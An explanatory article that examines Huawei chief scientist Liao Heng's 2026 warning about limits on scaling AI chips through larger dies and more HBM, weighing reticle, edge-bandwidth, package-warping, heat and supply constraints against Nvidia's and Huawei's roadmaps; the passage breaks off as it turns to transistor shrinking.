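# Liao Heng's claim that Nvidia will hit chip scaling limits, and Huawei's strategy under US sanctions

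## What Liao Heng said, and the background to it

Liao Heng is the chief semiconductor scientist at Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computer chips. In late July 2026 he gave a long interview, streamed in China, about the past and future of chip development. Foreign readers learned of it in early August from a Bloomberg report, which led with his warning about Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate the training and running of AI models. Liao said "there has to be a limit" to growth by "ever-increasing compute die and more HBM". The industry was still pushing, he said, but "once they cross that physical limit, there will be an avalanche".

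He also described Huawei's approach. US sanctions keep the company from the best chip factories and manufacturing equipment, so it tries to gain speed from how it arranges circuits, chips and whole computers, and relies less on shrinking transistors. Even if Nvidia's method reaches a limit, Huawei's alternative may still fall short, so the two ideas need separate tests.

### How an AI chip is made

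A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A factory builds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on the wafer, then adds layers of metal wire above them to connect them into circuits. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A "compute die" is one whose transistors mainly calculate rather than store data.

More transistors allow more calculations at once. Designers can add them by making each one smaller, so that more fit in the same area, or by using more silicon. Liao's quoted warning is about using more silicon and more memory. Much of the coverage confuses this with shrinking transistors, which involves different physics.

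Factories draw circuits with light, a process called lithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of one layer onto it, wash away part of the film, and etch or fill the material that this uncovers. Then they do it again, for dozens of layers. How fine a pattern the light can draw depends on its wavelength. Engineers estimate the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, as

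half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them have an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard machine has an NA of 0.33, which lowers the minimum to about 10 nanometres. Real production stays somewhat above both figures.

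Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. A factory with only DUV machines can still make finer patterns through multi-patterning, which either splits a dense pattern into sparser ones and prints them in turn, or uses extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines. The added steps take time, and small misalignments between them ruin some of the dies.

The industry calls each manufacturing generation a process node and names it in nanometres, such as 7, 5 or 3. The names once matched a physical dimension on the chip, but a "5-nanometre" chip now has no particular part of that size. Within one manufacturer's range, a smaller number still means a denser chip that usually runs faster or uses less power.

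Many companies that design chips own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry and makes Nvidia's main AI processors. Samsung and Intel also run foundries.

The "HBM" in Liao's sentence is high-bandwidth memory. A processor running a large AI model needs a constant flow of data from memory, and if the flow is too slow, its transistors sit idle, however many it has. HBM speeds up the flow by stacking memory dies, joining them with vertical wires, and placing the stack beside the compute die with a very wide connection between them. Both sit in one package, the assembly that holds the dies and links them to the circuit board. "More HBM" thus means more stacks, or taller ones, around each processor, and a larger compute die with more stacks needs a larger package.

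### How Huawei lost its foundry

Huawei formally established its chip design arm, HiSilicon, in 2004, according to Aaj TV's *Huawei's 'chip queen' etches her name in China's tech folklore*. TSMC manufactured HiSilicon's most advanced chips. By 2020 these included a 5-nanometre phone processor, which put Huawei on the same node as Apple.

The United States broke this arrangement in stages. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods, software or technology. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, dates Huawei's exclusion from advanced components to that year. But because TSMC made its chips in Taiwan, it could keep supplying Huawei as long as the chips contained little enough American content.

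In May 2020 the department closed the gap by requiring foreign factories that used American equipment or software, as every advanced foundry did, to get a licence before making chips to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, and its deliveries ended in mid-September. In August the department had also extended the rule to chips that other companies designed, so Huawei could not simply buy comparable parts off the shelf.

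Huawei still had its chip designers, but after losing its manufacturer it had to rely on China's own foundries, which had DUV lithography machines but no EUV ones. Later US export controls, aimed at China as a whole, made it harder for those foundries to buy equipment and for Chinese companies to buy foreign AI chips.

### Liao Heng

Liao has worked on most of the layers of computing that he talked about. At 14 he entered a youth class in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and he later did postdoctoral work at Princeton. In 1997 he joined PMC-Sierra, a Canadian company that made storage chips. DeepTech's *华为半导体首席科学家罕见露面，谈了什么？* (2026) ("Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist makes a rare appearance: what did he talk about?"), a Chinese summary of the interview, gives these details and also describes him as a core founder of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips.

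The editors' biographies for Liao and McColl's *Mathematics for Future Computing and Communication* describe Liao as a Huawei Fellow and chief scientist of both HiSilicon and Huawei's 2012 Laboratories, the company's central research organisation. They credit him with more than 30 patents and with work on storage controllers, server processors and AI processors. The dblp bibliography lists him as first author of a 2021 paper on the Ascend design.

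Reporters called the interview a rare public appearance. Liao does rarely appear on talk shows, but he has published his work. Another database's entry, *Heng Liao*, lists at least 13 papers between 1996 and 2025. Several of the latest are about joining many AI chips into one large computer, and one of those appeared in the proceedings of Hot Chips 2025, the American conference where chip companies present new designs. Liao has spent years building such systems, so he knows the subject well but also has a professional stake in his argument that a good system can make up for weaker chips.

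### The interview and its coverage

Zhang Xiaojun, who hosts a Chinese business interview show, interviewed Liao. DeepTech reported that the interview lasted nearly five hours, while Bloomberg reported four. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried Bloomberg's account as *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face*.

DeepTech quotes Liao as saying he spoke to leave behind engineers' stories that might help others, and to give students and colleagues a fuller view of how the industry had developed over several decades. He was also worried that the field would run short of people, and said he was astonished that few students now take an interest in processor hardware.

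Most of the later articles are not independent accounts of what he said. China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026) follows Bloomberg's report almost point by point and uses the same quotations. *韬定律让中国芯片有了另一条路！* (2026) ("The Tau law gives Chinese chips another road!"), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), does much the same. The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall* credits Bloomberg. So the coverage rests on about two independent accounts, Bloomberg's and DeepTech's, which report very different things from the same conversation. The English quotations are presumably translations, so their exact wording should not be given much weight.

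Between them the two accounts contain four claims that evidence can test:

- AI chips that grow by adding silicon and memory will reach a limit.
- The shrinking of transistors is running out.
- Good design of the whole system can compensate for weaker chips.
- The American and Chinese supply chains will separate, and each side must be able to make everything itself.

#### The limit and the avalanche

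Liao is quoted directly on bigger chips with more memory, and his words are less specific than the headlines. He asserted that a limit exists, but in the quoted sentences he did not say when it would take effect, at what size, or by what mechanism. The word "soon" is the reporter's. So is "Nvidia", at least here, since the name appears in the sentence introducing the quotation, while Liao refers to "they" and "the industry". It is reasonable to read this as a reference to Nvidia, which builds exactly this kind of chip, but its competitors do too. A limit on compute dies and HBM would also apply to Huawei's Ascend chips.

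China Daily strengthened the wording to "insurmountable physical limits". That doesn't fit well with a sentence about what happens once the industry has crossed the limit. A limit that a company can cross sounds more like a threshold past which heat, cost or defects increase quickly than like a law of nature. It is unclear from the quotation which of these Liao meant.

The word "avalanche" is even vaguer. 快科技 took it to mean that the whole semiconductor industry would fall into an avalanche-like stagnation. That is possible, but avalanches are usually fast, and the word could just as easily mean a sudden failure, in which a generation of products does not work or does not sell. Readers need to know which Liao meant to check the forecast, because stagnation would show up as smaller and smaller gains from each new chip, and a sudden failure as delays and cancellations.

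DeepTech sorted the interview into ten main points, and the warning is not among them. Liao may have made it only in passing, or DeepTech's editors may have found other things more interesting, but the omission suggests that the avalanche was not his main point. The ten points do include an economic warning. In DeepTech's paraphrase, demand for AI computing is booming because the market for models has not yet settled, and once a few companies dominate that market, they will squeeze the profits of the chipmakers that supply them. This could hurt Nvidia badly even if its chips never reach a physical limit.

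#### Shrinking transistors

Bloomberg's reporter wrote that, in Liao's view, the long practice of making circuits smaller and denser "will soon run out of runway". This is a paraphrase, with no supporting quotation. Later in the same article, as published in The Star, Liao apparently shares a common view that foundries "may eventually run into a wall", which is a different forecast from "soon". The article adds that TSMC, Intel and Samsung all have roadmaps reaching years ahead.

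DeepTech's version is more careful and more useful. In it, the economic benefit of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip at a lower cost for each) had already failed by the 16- and 7-nanometre generations, but speed and energy efficiency kept improving. If that is right, shrinking transistors still makes chips better but is worse value for money than it used to be. Nvidia's customers have been willing to pay almost anything for faster chips, and a company in that position can accept worse value for quite a long time.

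#### System design as compensation

In DeepTech's summary, Liao accepts that a single Huawei chip can't match Nvidia's best, and Bloomberg doesn't report him claiming otherwise. Huawei stopped trying to compete chip for chip and set out to make up the difference by linking many chips into clusters and fitting software and hardware closely to each other. Liao's practical rule for this was that engineers should try out ideas in software first and use the results to guide the next hardware design, because a new chip design takes about 18 months to go through manufacture, while programmers can change software within hours.

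In the trade press, *Huawei's 18-tier pagoda challenges Nvidia's chip-scaling playbook* (Li, 2026) presented Huawei's case as one about system architecture, faster data movement and closer coordination between chips, software and AI models. The pagoda is Liao's picture of the industry as 18 layers, from raw materials up to applications, in which the weakest layer holds back all the others. Liao also praised the AI company DeepSeek for designing models around scarce computing power. Much of this draws on Tau scaling, a framework that He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, published in May 2026. It measures progress by the time signals and data take to travel instead of by transistor size.

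Liao made one forecast with a date, and it was about Huawei. He said that later in 2026, outside firms such as SemiAnalysis and TechInsights would take apart the company's next phone chip, the first it had built with a new method of stacking circuits, and the world would then see how the method narrows the gap with competitors. This is a fair test, since Huawei does not control the result. But a phone chip has a small die, a small power budget and no HBM, so the test would give only limited evidence about AI processors.

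#### Two supply chains

The Star quotes Liao as saying of the separation of the two countries' industries that "each side has to build its own complete manufacturing and supply capabilities". He said this was a matter of survival, even if the two sides avoided any serious clash.

The sentence is as much advice as prediction. The advice is hard to dispute for Huawei after 2020, but less obviously right for the American side, whose chips depend on a Taiwanese foundry, Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. Those suppliers are in friendly countries, and Nvidia has so far prospered without a complete domestic supply chain.

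### What Huawei stands to gain

Huawei competes with Nvidia and would benefit if customers, investors and officials believed all four claims. In September 2026 Huawei released notes of a talk to new employees by Guo Ping, the chairman of its supervisory board. Guo told them that in computing "Huawei's goal is to become Nvidia", according to *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026).

Liao argues that the contest between single chips is over, and the kind of machine he favors instead is one that his employer, Huawei, sells. A year earlier, Xu Zhijun, one of the company's rotating chairmen, had named the combination of "supernodes" and "superclusters" as its core AI strategy (Sun, 2025, *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*). A supernode is a group of AI chips with links so fast that software can treat them as one computer.

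The Next Web says most directly that a company cut off from advanced lithography has an interest in arguing that conventional chip scaling is ending for everyone. The paper by Huawei's He Tingbo, which ZeR0 (2026) translated into Chinese in full in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, acknowledges that the constraint comes earlier and is more severe for organisations without the most advanced lithography equipment. Zhang Xiaohui of the Beijing News, 张 (2026), reports in *近万字座谈纪要，华为监事会主席郭平谈大模型、半导体等业务布局* that Guo similarly called the new approach valuable to the whole industry but more urgent for Huawei, because its manufacturing constraints are more severe.

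Liao may still be right. Engineers who run into a problem early are often the first to describe it properly, and Nvidia has an equal interest in denying that there is a scaling limit. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Huawei's stacking method a breakthrough while also saying it is no threat. Measurements by people who work for neither company deserve more weight.

One such group is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. It estimates that Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If both companies follow their published plans, the performance gap per chip will grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the main bottleneck in Huawei's production is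 a shortage of HBM, the same component that Liao expects to help bring Nvidia to its limit.

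## Whether chips with more silicon and more memory reach a limit

Huawei's shortage of HBM will end when somebody builds enough memory factories. The limit Liao described would have to come from the physics of large dies and packages, so that more money and time could not remove it. He did not say what the limit was, but there are four candidates: a lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, a die has limited edge for data to cross, a package bends if it gets too big, and silicon gives off heat when it computes.

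Huawei has published a full argument only about the edge, in a paper by He Tingbo that appeared two months before the interview. Liao probably had that argument in mind, though his quoted words don't confirm it.

### The largest die a machine can print

A lithography machine projects a master pattern, called the reticle, onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The image stays sharp over a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine prints one field, then moves the wafer and prints the next, so an ordinary die cannot exceed 858 square millimetres, a maximum known as the reticle limit.

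Nvidia came close to the limit on die size years ago with its Hopper-generation H100, whose die covers 814 square millimetres. The "ever-increasing compute die" that The Star quotes must therefore mean more pieces of silicon, since a single piece can hardly get bigger. As Epoch AI explains, chipmakers now place several dies side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries signals between them. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies in this way, with eight stacks of HBM around them.

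The reticle limit will soon tighten for some designs. The newest EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55 and can draw finer lines, but their optics shrink the pattern eight times in one direction instead of four. That halves the area they can print in one exposure to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. Designers who want the finer lines must either accept smaller dies or print each die in two halves and align them along a seam.

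Defects would discourage very large dies even if the optics allowed them. If flaws land on the wafer at random, the share of dies with no flaw is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 42% of full-reticle dies come out perfect, against 65% of dies half that size. Nvidia softens the loss by switching off faulty blocks and selling the rest of the die.

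The American company Cerebras got around the reticle limit differently. It prints ordinary fields, adds wires across the gaps between them, and uses most of a wafer as a single chip of about 46,000 square millimetres, with spare cores to replace faulty ones. The reticle limit is real, but Nvidia has already exceeded it by using two dies, without an avalanche following.

### The edge argument

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* starts from the usual layout of an AI chip. The compute die sits in the centre of the package. HBM stacks and the circuits that communicate with other chips line the die's edges, and voltage regulators surround the package. According to the paper, all data and electric current must cross the edge of the die to reach the transistors inside.

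Take a square die with sides of length N. Let c be the calculations per second that each square millimetre can do, and b the data per second that can cross each millimetre of edge. Then

compute = c × N²

bandwidth = 4b × N

bandwidth per unit of compute = 4b / (c × N)

A die with 25-millimetre sides has 625 square millimetres of silicon and 100 millimetres of edge. Double the sides to 50 millimetres, and it has 2,500 square millimetres of silicon but only 200 millimetres of edge. It can do four times as many calculations with twice as much data, so each calculation gets half as much. Another doubling leaves a quarter. (The larger sizes exceed the reticle limit, so in practice the "die" would be a tight block of several.)

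He applies the same reasoning to power and to links with other chips, and concludes that 2.5D packaging stalls however good the transistors get. In the formula, better transistors even lower the ratio further, because they raise c.

The basic geometry behind Liao's argument is sound. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a stack of HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell, needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor. Those wires have to be short, so the stack must sit right against the die. Designers can usually give only two edges of the die to memory, because they need the other two for links out of the package. But Liao's conclusion also depends on four other assumptions, each of which is doubtful.

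#### The data that crosses each millimetre

The first is that b stays fixed. Nvidia's Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, are a good test of this because they have almost the same layout. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives the peak computing speeds of both, and Wccftech gives Rubin's memory figures. The table adds Nvidia's published figures for the older chips and press estimates of Rubin's power. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The calculations here use 4-bit numbers, a coarse format that works well enough for AI models.

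| Generation | Compute dies | HBM stacks | Memory bandwidth | Peak 4-bit compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, 2022) | 1 | 5 | 3.35 TB/s | No 4-bit mode | 700 W |
| Blackwell (B200, 2024) | 2 | 8 | 8 TB/s | 10 petaflops | 1,000–1,200 W |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 8 | 22 TB/s | 50 petaflops | About 1,800–2,300 W, reported |
| Rubin Ultra (2027), as shown in March 2026 | 4 | 16 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
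| Rubin Ultra, as later reported | 2 | Probably 8 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Feynman (2028) | Stacked | Custom HBM | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.75 from Blackwell to Rubin, with the same number of dies and memory stacks and roughly the same length of edge connecting them. The gain came from the move from HBM3E to HBM4, which doubles the data wires per stack from 1,024 to 2,048 and runs each wire faster. This increase more than offsets one doubling of N.

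The connections can get even denser. Chipmakers join a die to the base beneath it with tiny solder bumps, and the number that fit in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their spacing. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Intel has validated a bump spacing of about 35 micrometres in its 2.5D technology, down from 45 in an existing server processor. That gives about 65% more connections in the same area, and Intel has also built test samples at 25 micrometres.

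Yet Rubin's computing speed rose fivefold, so its bandwidth per petaflop fell from 0.8 to 0.44 terabytes per second. He predicted a fall, but her geometric argument can't explain this one because the dies did not grow. Compute per square millimetre improved faster than memory bandwidth did. The size of the fall is also somewhat uncertain, because 50 petaflops is Nvidia's peak figure for running models, which real workloads seldom reach.

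#### The shape of the chip

The second assumption is that the silicon forms a square. If a designer sets dies out in a row instead, each die keeps its two long outer edges, so the edge available for memory grows as fast as the compute. The edge grows more slowly than the compute when dies are added in both directions, as in a three-by-three block, where the middle die has no outer edge.

The early design of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, had four dies and 16 stacks of HBM, according to market rumours repeated in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). That is four stacks per die, the same as Blackwell and Rubin, so memory would have grown in proportion to compute.

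Larger packages look less favourable. TSMC's roadmap (2026) includes one with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, or two stacks per die. This is probably the best evidence from outside Huawei for He's argument, because TSMC packages Nvidia's chips and has a strong incentive to fit in more memory if it can. Each stack will be faster by the time this package is made, so the bandwidth per die may still rise, but it will have to rise a lot to keep up with better transistors.

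#### How power gets in

He's case is weakest on power delivery. Current enters a modern AI processor through thousands of solder bumps spread over its whole underside, not through its edge, and the number of bumps grows with the chip's area. The voltage regulators often sit around the package, so current has to flow sideways through the circuit board to reach the die, and that route becomes crowded and wastes energy. But engineers can mount regulators on the underside of the board, directly below the chip, without stacking any logic.

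#### How much data the work needs

The last assumption is that a chip with four times the compute needs four times the data. For some work it doesn't.

AI training consists largely of multiplying big matrices (grids of numbers). The processor loads square blocks of them into memory on the die and reuses each number many times. A block with s numbers along each side takes about s² loads and allows about s³ calculations, so the number of calculations per load grows with s. If the sides of the die double and the same share of it goes to on-die memory, the memory holds four times as many numbers, s doubles, and each calculation needs half as much data from outside. The edge also supplies half as much data per calculation, so the two effects cancel and the bigger chip does not run short of data.

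Generating text, by contrast, requires the processor to read through the model's stored numbers for each new word fragment and do only a few calculations with each number, unless it serves many users at once. It also has to read back the stored context of each conversation, which different users mostly can't share. For this work, the rate at which data can cross the chip's edge does limit a bigger chip. This fits the narrower version of Liao's claim in The Next Web, that progress in AI chips depends on memory bandwidth as much as on raw compute. It also makes the claim more important commercially, because companies that serve chatbots and agents to the public spend much of their computing power generating text.

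### Gelsinger's complaint about HBM

Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until 2024 and has no obvious reason to help Huawei, takes a similar view of HBM. *“芯片大佬”Pat Gelsinger：从存储、光互联、电气到网络架构*, 董's Chinese account of an October 2026 interview, quotes him calling it "hideous memory" but the best available. Gelsinger complained that it stores too little in a given space, gets its data out only along the edge, uses a lot of power and has problems with heat.

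He also doubted that taller stacks are the answer. If each added layer has some chance of failing, the chance that the whole stack works falls exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if 97% of layers come out well, 89% of four-layer stacks work, but only 61% of 16-layer stacks and 38% of 32-layer stacks do. Gelsinger thought two to four layers was the best compromise. Memory makers already sell 12-layer stacks, so their losses per layer must be far smaller than in this example, but each extra layer still lowers the share of stacks that work.

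Taller memory stacks would do little for the edge problem. They hold more data, but bandwidth depends mainly on the wires between the stack and the processor.

Gelsinger proposes a new kind of memory made from ferroelectric materials, which store a bit as the direction of their electric polarisation. He expects it soon, but he has invested in a start-up working on it, so his forecast deserves less weight. His list of HBM's faults is easier to accept, since other engineers say much the same. Those faults are reasons to replace HBM, and a replacement would be as useful to Nvidia as to anyone.

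### How large a package can get

TSMC measures its packages in reticles of 858 square millimetres each. Its main packaging technology is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), its version of 2.5D packaging. A larger one, SoW-X, spreads dies and memory across much of a wafer. In its 2025 roadmap, TSMC promised a 9.5-reticle package for 2027. The table combines that roadmap with the 2026 one and with the stack counts SemiWiki reports for the largest versions.

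| Package | Planned production | Approximate area | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, 5.5 reticles | In production in 2026 | 4,700 mm² | Varies by product |
| CoWoS, 9.5 reticles (2025 roadmap) | 2027 | 8,200 mm² | 12 or more |
| CoWoS, 14 reticles | 2028 | 12,000 mm² | 20 |
| CoWoS, over 14 reticles | 2029 | Over 12,000 mm² | Up to 24 |
| SoW-X, 40 reticles | 2029 | 34,000 mm² | Equivalent of 64 |

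The company would not plan to enlarge its packages sevenfold in three years if it expected to reach a limit soon. But these are only plans, and the company has an interest in promoting them because it sells packaging. A whole 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 82 reticles, so after 2029 packages can double in size only once more before they fill a wafer. After that, designers have to link separate packages, which they already do.

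Bending is likely to limit package size before wafer size does. TSMC has told reporters that 98% of its 5.5-reticle packages come out well, according to TrendForce. If random flaws were the only danger, a 14-reticle package of the same quality would still yield about 95%. But silicon shrinks by roughly three millionths of its length per degree Celsius of cooling, and the organic substrate underneath, mostly resin and glass fibre, shrinks about five times as much. Solder sets at around 220 °C. As a 14-reticle package cools from there to room temperature, the substrate would, if free to move, shrink roughly 0.13 millimetres more than the silicon between the centre and the edge, about the distance from one solder bump to the next. Because the solder holds them together, the package bends. For a given curvature, the bow grows with the square of the width, so a 14-reticle package would bow about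 two and a half times as much as today's 5.5-reticle package.

This is the only candidate that could take effect suddenly. Solder bumps can absorb some bending, but if they bend too far, many joints may fail together. That would fit Liao's talk of crossing a limit.

Rubin Ultra may already have reached such a limit. In March 2026 Nvidia displayed a version with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* described as the first AI processor with that much memory. Within weeks TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that the foundry was still planning for two dies. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis then said that Nvidia had dropped the four-die design because it was too hard to manufacture. Tom's Hardware added that cooling four such dies was also a serious problem. Wccftech reported that Nvidia would instead group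 the smaller packages on a circuit board. The same article said that an early heat spreader for the ordinary Rubin had failed its warping requirements in volume production and delayed the chip.

These stories rest on supply-chain sources and one analyst firm, and Nvidia has said little about them. When reporters asked about a delay to the rack meant for Rubin Ultra, the company replied only "Our roadmap is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). But Jensen Huang described the underlying difficulty in an October 2026 interview, summarised by 砺石商业评论 in *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026) ("What key information did Jensen Huang reveal in his latest in-depth interview?"). He said that packages keep getting larger and hold more chips, that it is hard to reach the necessary precision with organic materials, and that differences in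 thermal expansion make warping and defects extremely hard to handle.

Nvidia seems to have met a limit on package size in 2026 and had to halve the silicon in one planned product. This is the strongest support for Liao's claim in the public record. But it doesn't look like an avalanche, because Nvidia fell back on a design it knew how to build and accepted slower links between the two halves. If TSMC delivers a ten-die package in 2028, the four-die Rubin Ultra will turn out to have been only too early.

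### Moving memory, power and links off the edge

He's paper ends by proposing a way around the limit, which she calls 3D Folding. If the edge of the die is too short for the connections it needs, designers can move them to the flat faces. They can bond memory directly on top of the logic, bring power in through the back of the silicon, and replace electrical links with optical ones beside the processor. The capacity of connections through a face grows with N², as compute does, so the ratio of capacity to compute stops falling.

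Nvidia can do all of this too, and has scheduled much of it. Huang confirmed in March 2026 that Feynman, due in 2028, will have stacked compute dies, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). TSMC plans to stack dies made on A14, one of its most advanced future processes, on each other in 2029. A TSMC vice president told Focus Taiwan that the company's A16 process, which delivers power from the back of the wafer, was on track for production in the second half of 2026. A later process, A12, will also deliver power from the back, according to t.media.

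Optical links are coming more slowly. NVIDIA (2026) says that its Feynman platform will use both copper and co-packaged optics, which put the converter between electricity and light inside the processor's package. SemiAnalysis (2026) expects Nvidia to first use such optics between processors a generation earlier, in a large Rubin Ultra system. TSMC began making an optical component for this purpose in 2026, and says it is four times as energy-efficient as copper, with a tenth of the delay. But according to 张雅琦's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in July that large volumes would slip to late 2028 or 2029. Gelsinger also put the turning point in those years. He would use light for all links that leave the package but keep electrical wires between processor and memory. Optics would then free the edges now used for outside links, but solving the memory problem would still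 depend on stacking.

He Tingbo writes that Huawei's Ascend processors will rely on a mix of established techniques until about 2030, including side-by-side dies and standard kinds of stacking. Around 2030, the Ascend 990 will introduce the method of folding logic across layers that Huawei first used in its phone chip. If both companies keep to their plans, Nvidia will start stacking its AI processors about two years before Huawei starts folding the logic in its own.

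The edge argument therefore gives good reason to expect side-by-side packaging to reach its limit, but little reason to expect that Nvidia will stop scaling when it does. Huang already accepts part of the premise. In September 2026 he told investors that Moore's law had ended and that Nvidia's answer was to join dies through CoWoS and whole processors through its fast NVLink connections, as 芯智讯's *黄仁勋：我们投1块拿回100块，这算循环融资？* (2026) reports. He added that a company without good links between processors was "dead".

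### Heat

Stacking has a price, and it may turn out to be the limit that matters most.

Heat leaves a flat chip through its face, which grows with N², so heat has no edge problem. But the heat per square millimetre has risen. The H100 draws about 0.9 watts per square millimetre of compute die, including the power its memory uses. Rubin would draw about 1.1 watts per square millimetre at 1,800 watts, and about 1.4 at 2,300 watts. Nvidia now cools Rubin entirely with liquid, but the water can be as warm as 45 °C, which suggests that flat chips still have some margin.

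Stacking one Rubin die on another, with both at full power, doubles the heat per square millimetre of footprint. The lower die's heat also has to pass through the upper die or leave through the substrate, which conducts heat badly. Heat is a bigger problem when memory is stacked on logic, because the memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away faster at higher temperatures.

The revised version of He's paper, which ZeR0 translated, calls heat a key challenge and says that the designers of the phone chip deliberately avoided folding high-power circuits or placing them close together. A phone chip has plenty of lower-power circuits to fold instead, but an AI processor consists mostly of arithmetic units that all get hot at once under full load, so its designers will have much less choice about what to fold.

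Stacking could let a chip do more work for the same heat if the energy saved by shortening some data paths is large enough. Moving a bit a few micrometres down into the next die takes far less energy than moving it across a package. Liao estimates that moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, but that includes links between racks, which stacking does not shorten, so the saving within one package must be smaller. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei has yet published measurements from a stacked AI processor at full power, so the size of the gain is a guess.

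Heat could also limit both companies. If stacked logic runs too hot, Nvidia cannot use it to get past the edge limit, and Huawei loses the main part of its plan for the 2030s. Nvidia would then have the better transistors, which give off less heat for the same work.

### Shortages

In 2026, most of the limits on the growth of AI computing were shortages. Huang told the same investors that his forecast of 70% revenue growth for the following year was based on what suppliers could deliver, and that demand would support much faster growth.

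Observers disagree about which shortage is worst. At a conference in October, Patel named substrates, the boards inside the package that carry the interposer, because the Japanese companies that make them were expanding cautiously. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed to memory. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each new AI processor takes capacity away from every other kind of computer. 李 reports both views in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, along with gross margins of 88 to 90% at the memory makers. Much of the new capacity will not arrive until 2028 or later. An anonymous analyst quoted in 叶's *网红芯片分析师”P Equity访谈* expects the substrate shortage to last until 2028 and perhaps beyond 2030.

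Patel worried less about electricity, because data centre owners can install gas turbines or fuel cells on site. Huang took nearly the opposite view in his October interview, saying that land, power and construction workers would be the main bottleneck in 2027. His interviewer put announced demand for chips at about 50 gigawatts, with sites and power for only 35 to 40. Both men could be right, since some owners have a connected site and are waiting for chips, while others have chips on order and may be waiting for a transformer.

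One way to tell a shortage from a physical limit is whether higher prices can fix it. When memory is scarce, its price rises, makers earn huge profits, and they build factories until the scarcity ends. TSMC is already increasing its advanced packaging capacity by more than 80% a year. But when a package warps more than its solder can withstand, spending more won't produce a working one until someone finds a better material or a different design.

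Some of the problems are both physical difficulties and supply shortages. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) finds that packaging difficulty increasingly constrains HBM growth, because manufacturers have to join ever thinner dies through ever finer connections. Substrates are scarce partly because few factories can make them, and partly because the largest AI packages need bigger and flatter ones. A physical difficulty can appear first as a low yield, then as a shortage, and only later as a recognised limit. The shortages of 2026 therefore do not prove Liao right, but if he is right, they could be hiding the early signs of a limit.

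### What would confirm the claim

The first test will be Rubin Ultra, in 2027. If it ships with two dies and Nvidia's competitors also retreat from four, packages have reached a size that the industry cannot yet exceed. Nvidia's retreat would support Liao's claim if Nvidia gives up the larger package because it warps or overheats, but not if Nvidia postpones it because substrates are sold out.

TSMC's 14-reticle package is due a year later. A delay of a few months would mean little, since new packages are often late. If TSMC cancelled it or built it with much less silicon than planned, that would be strong evidence of a limit on package size.

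Feynman is the most important case because it would show whether stacking dies gets past the limit. If it ships in 2028 with stacked dies and generates text much faster than Rubin Ultra for the same power, then the limit applies only to side-by-side packaging, and Nvidia has passed it. If Nvidia goes back to placing dies side by side, or has to run the stacked ones so slowly that two layers do little more than one, Liao's claim holds in its strong form. Independent measurements of text generation would be the fairest evidence, since a chip with a higher peak in petaflops can still spend its time waiting for memory.

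AMD and Google also build AI chips from large dies and HBM, and they depend on much the same suppliers as Nvidia. If Liao meant "avalanche" as a sudden failure, several of these companies should have to cancel or shrink their designs within a year or two of each other, at a time when memory and substrates are plentiful.

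## Shrinking transistors and Huawei's proposal to measure time instead

Packages and memory account for only part of each new AI chip's gain in speed. Much of the rest comes from better transistors, and Liao expects that gain to run out as well. The full argument is in He Tingbo's paper, which also contains the edge argument. She presented the paper on 25 May 2026 at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems in Shanghai, and posted it the same day on ChinaXiv, a site for sharing research papers before review. A revised version followed on 3 July, and the journal *Science China Information Sciences* published the paper in August.

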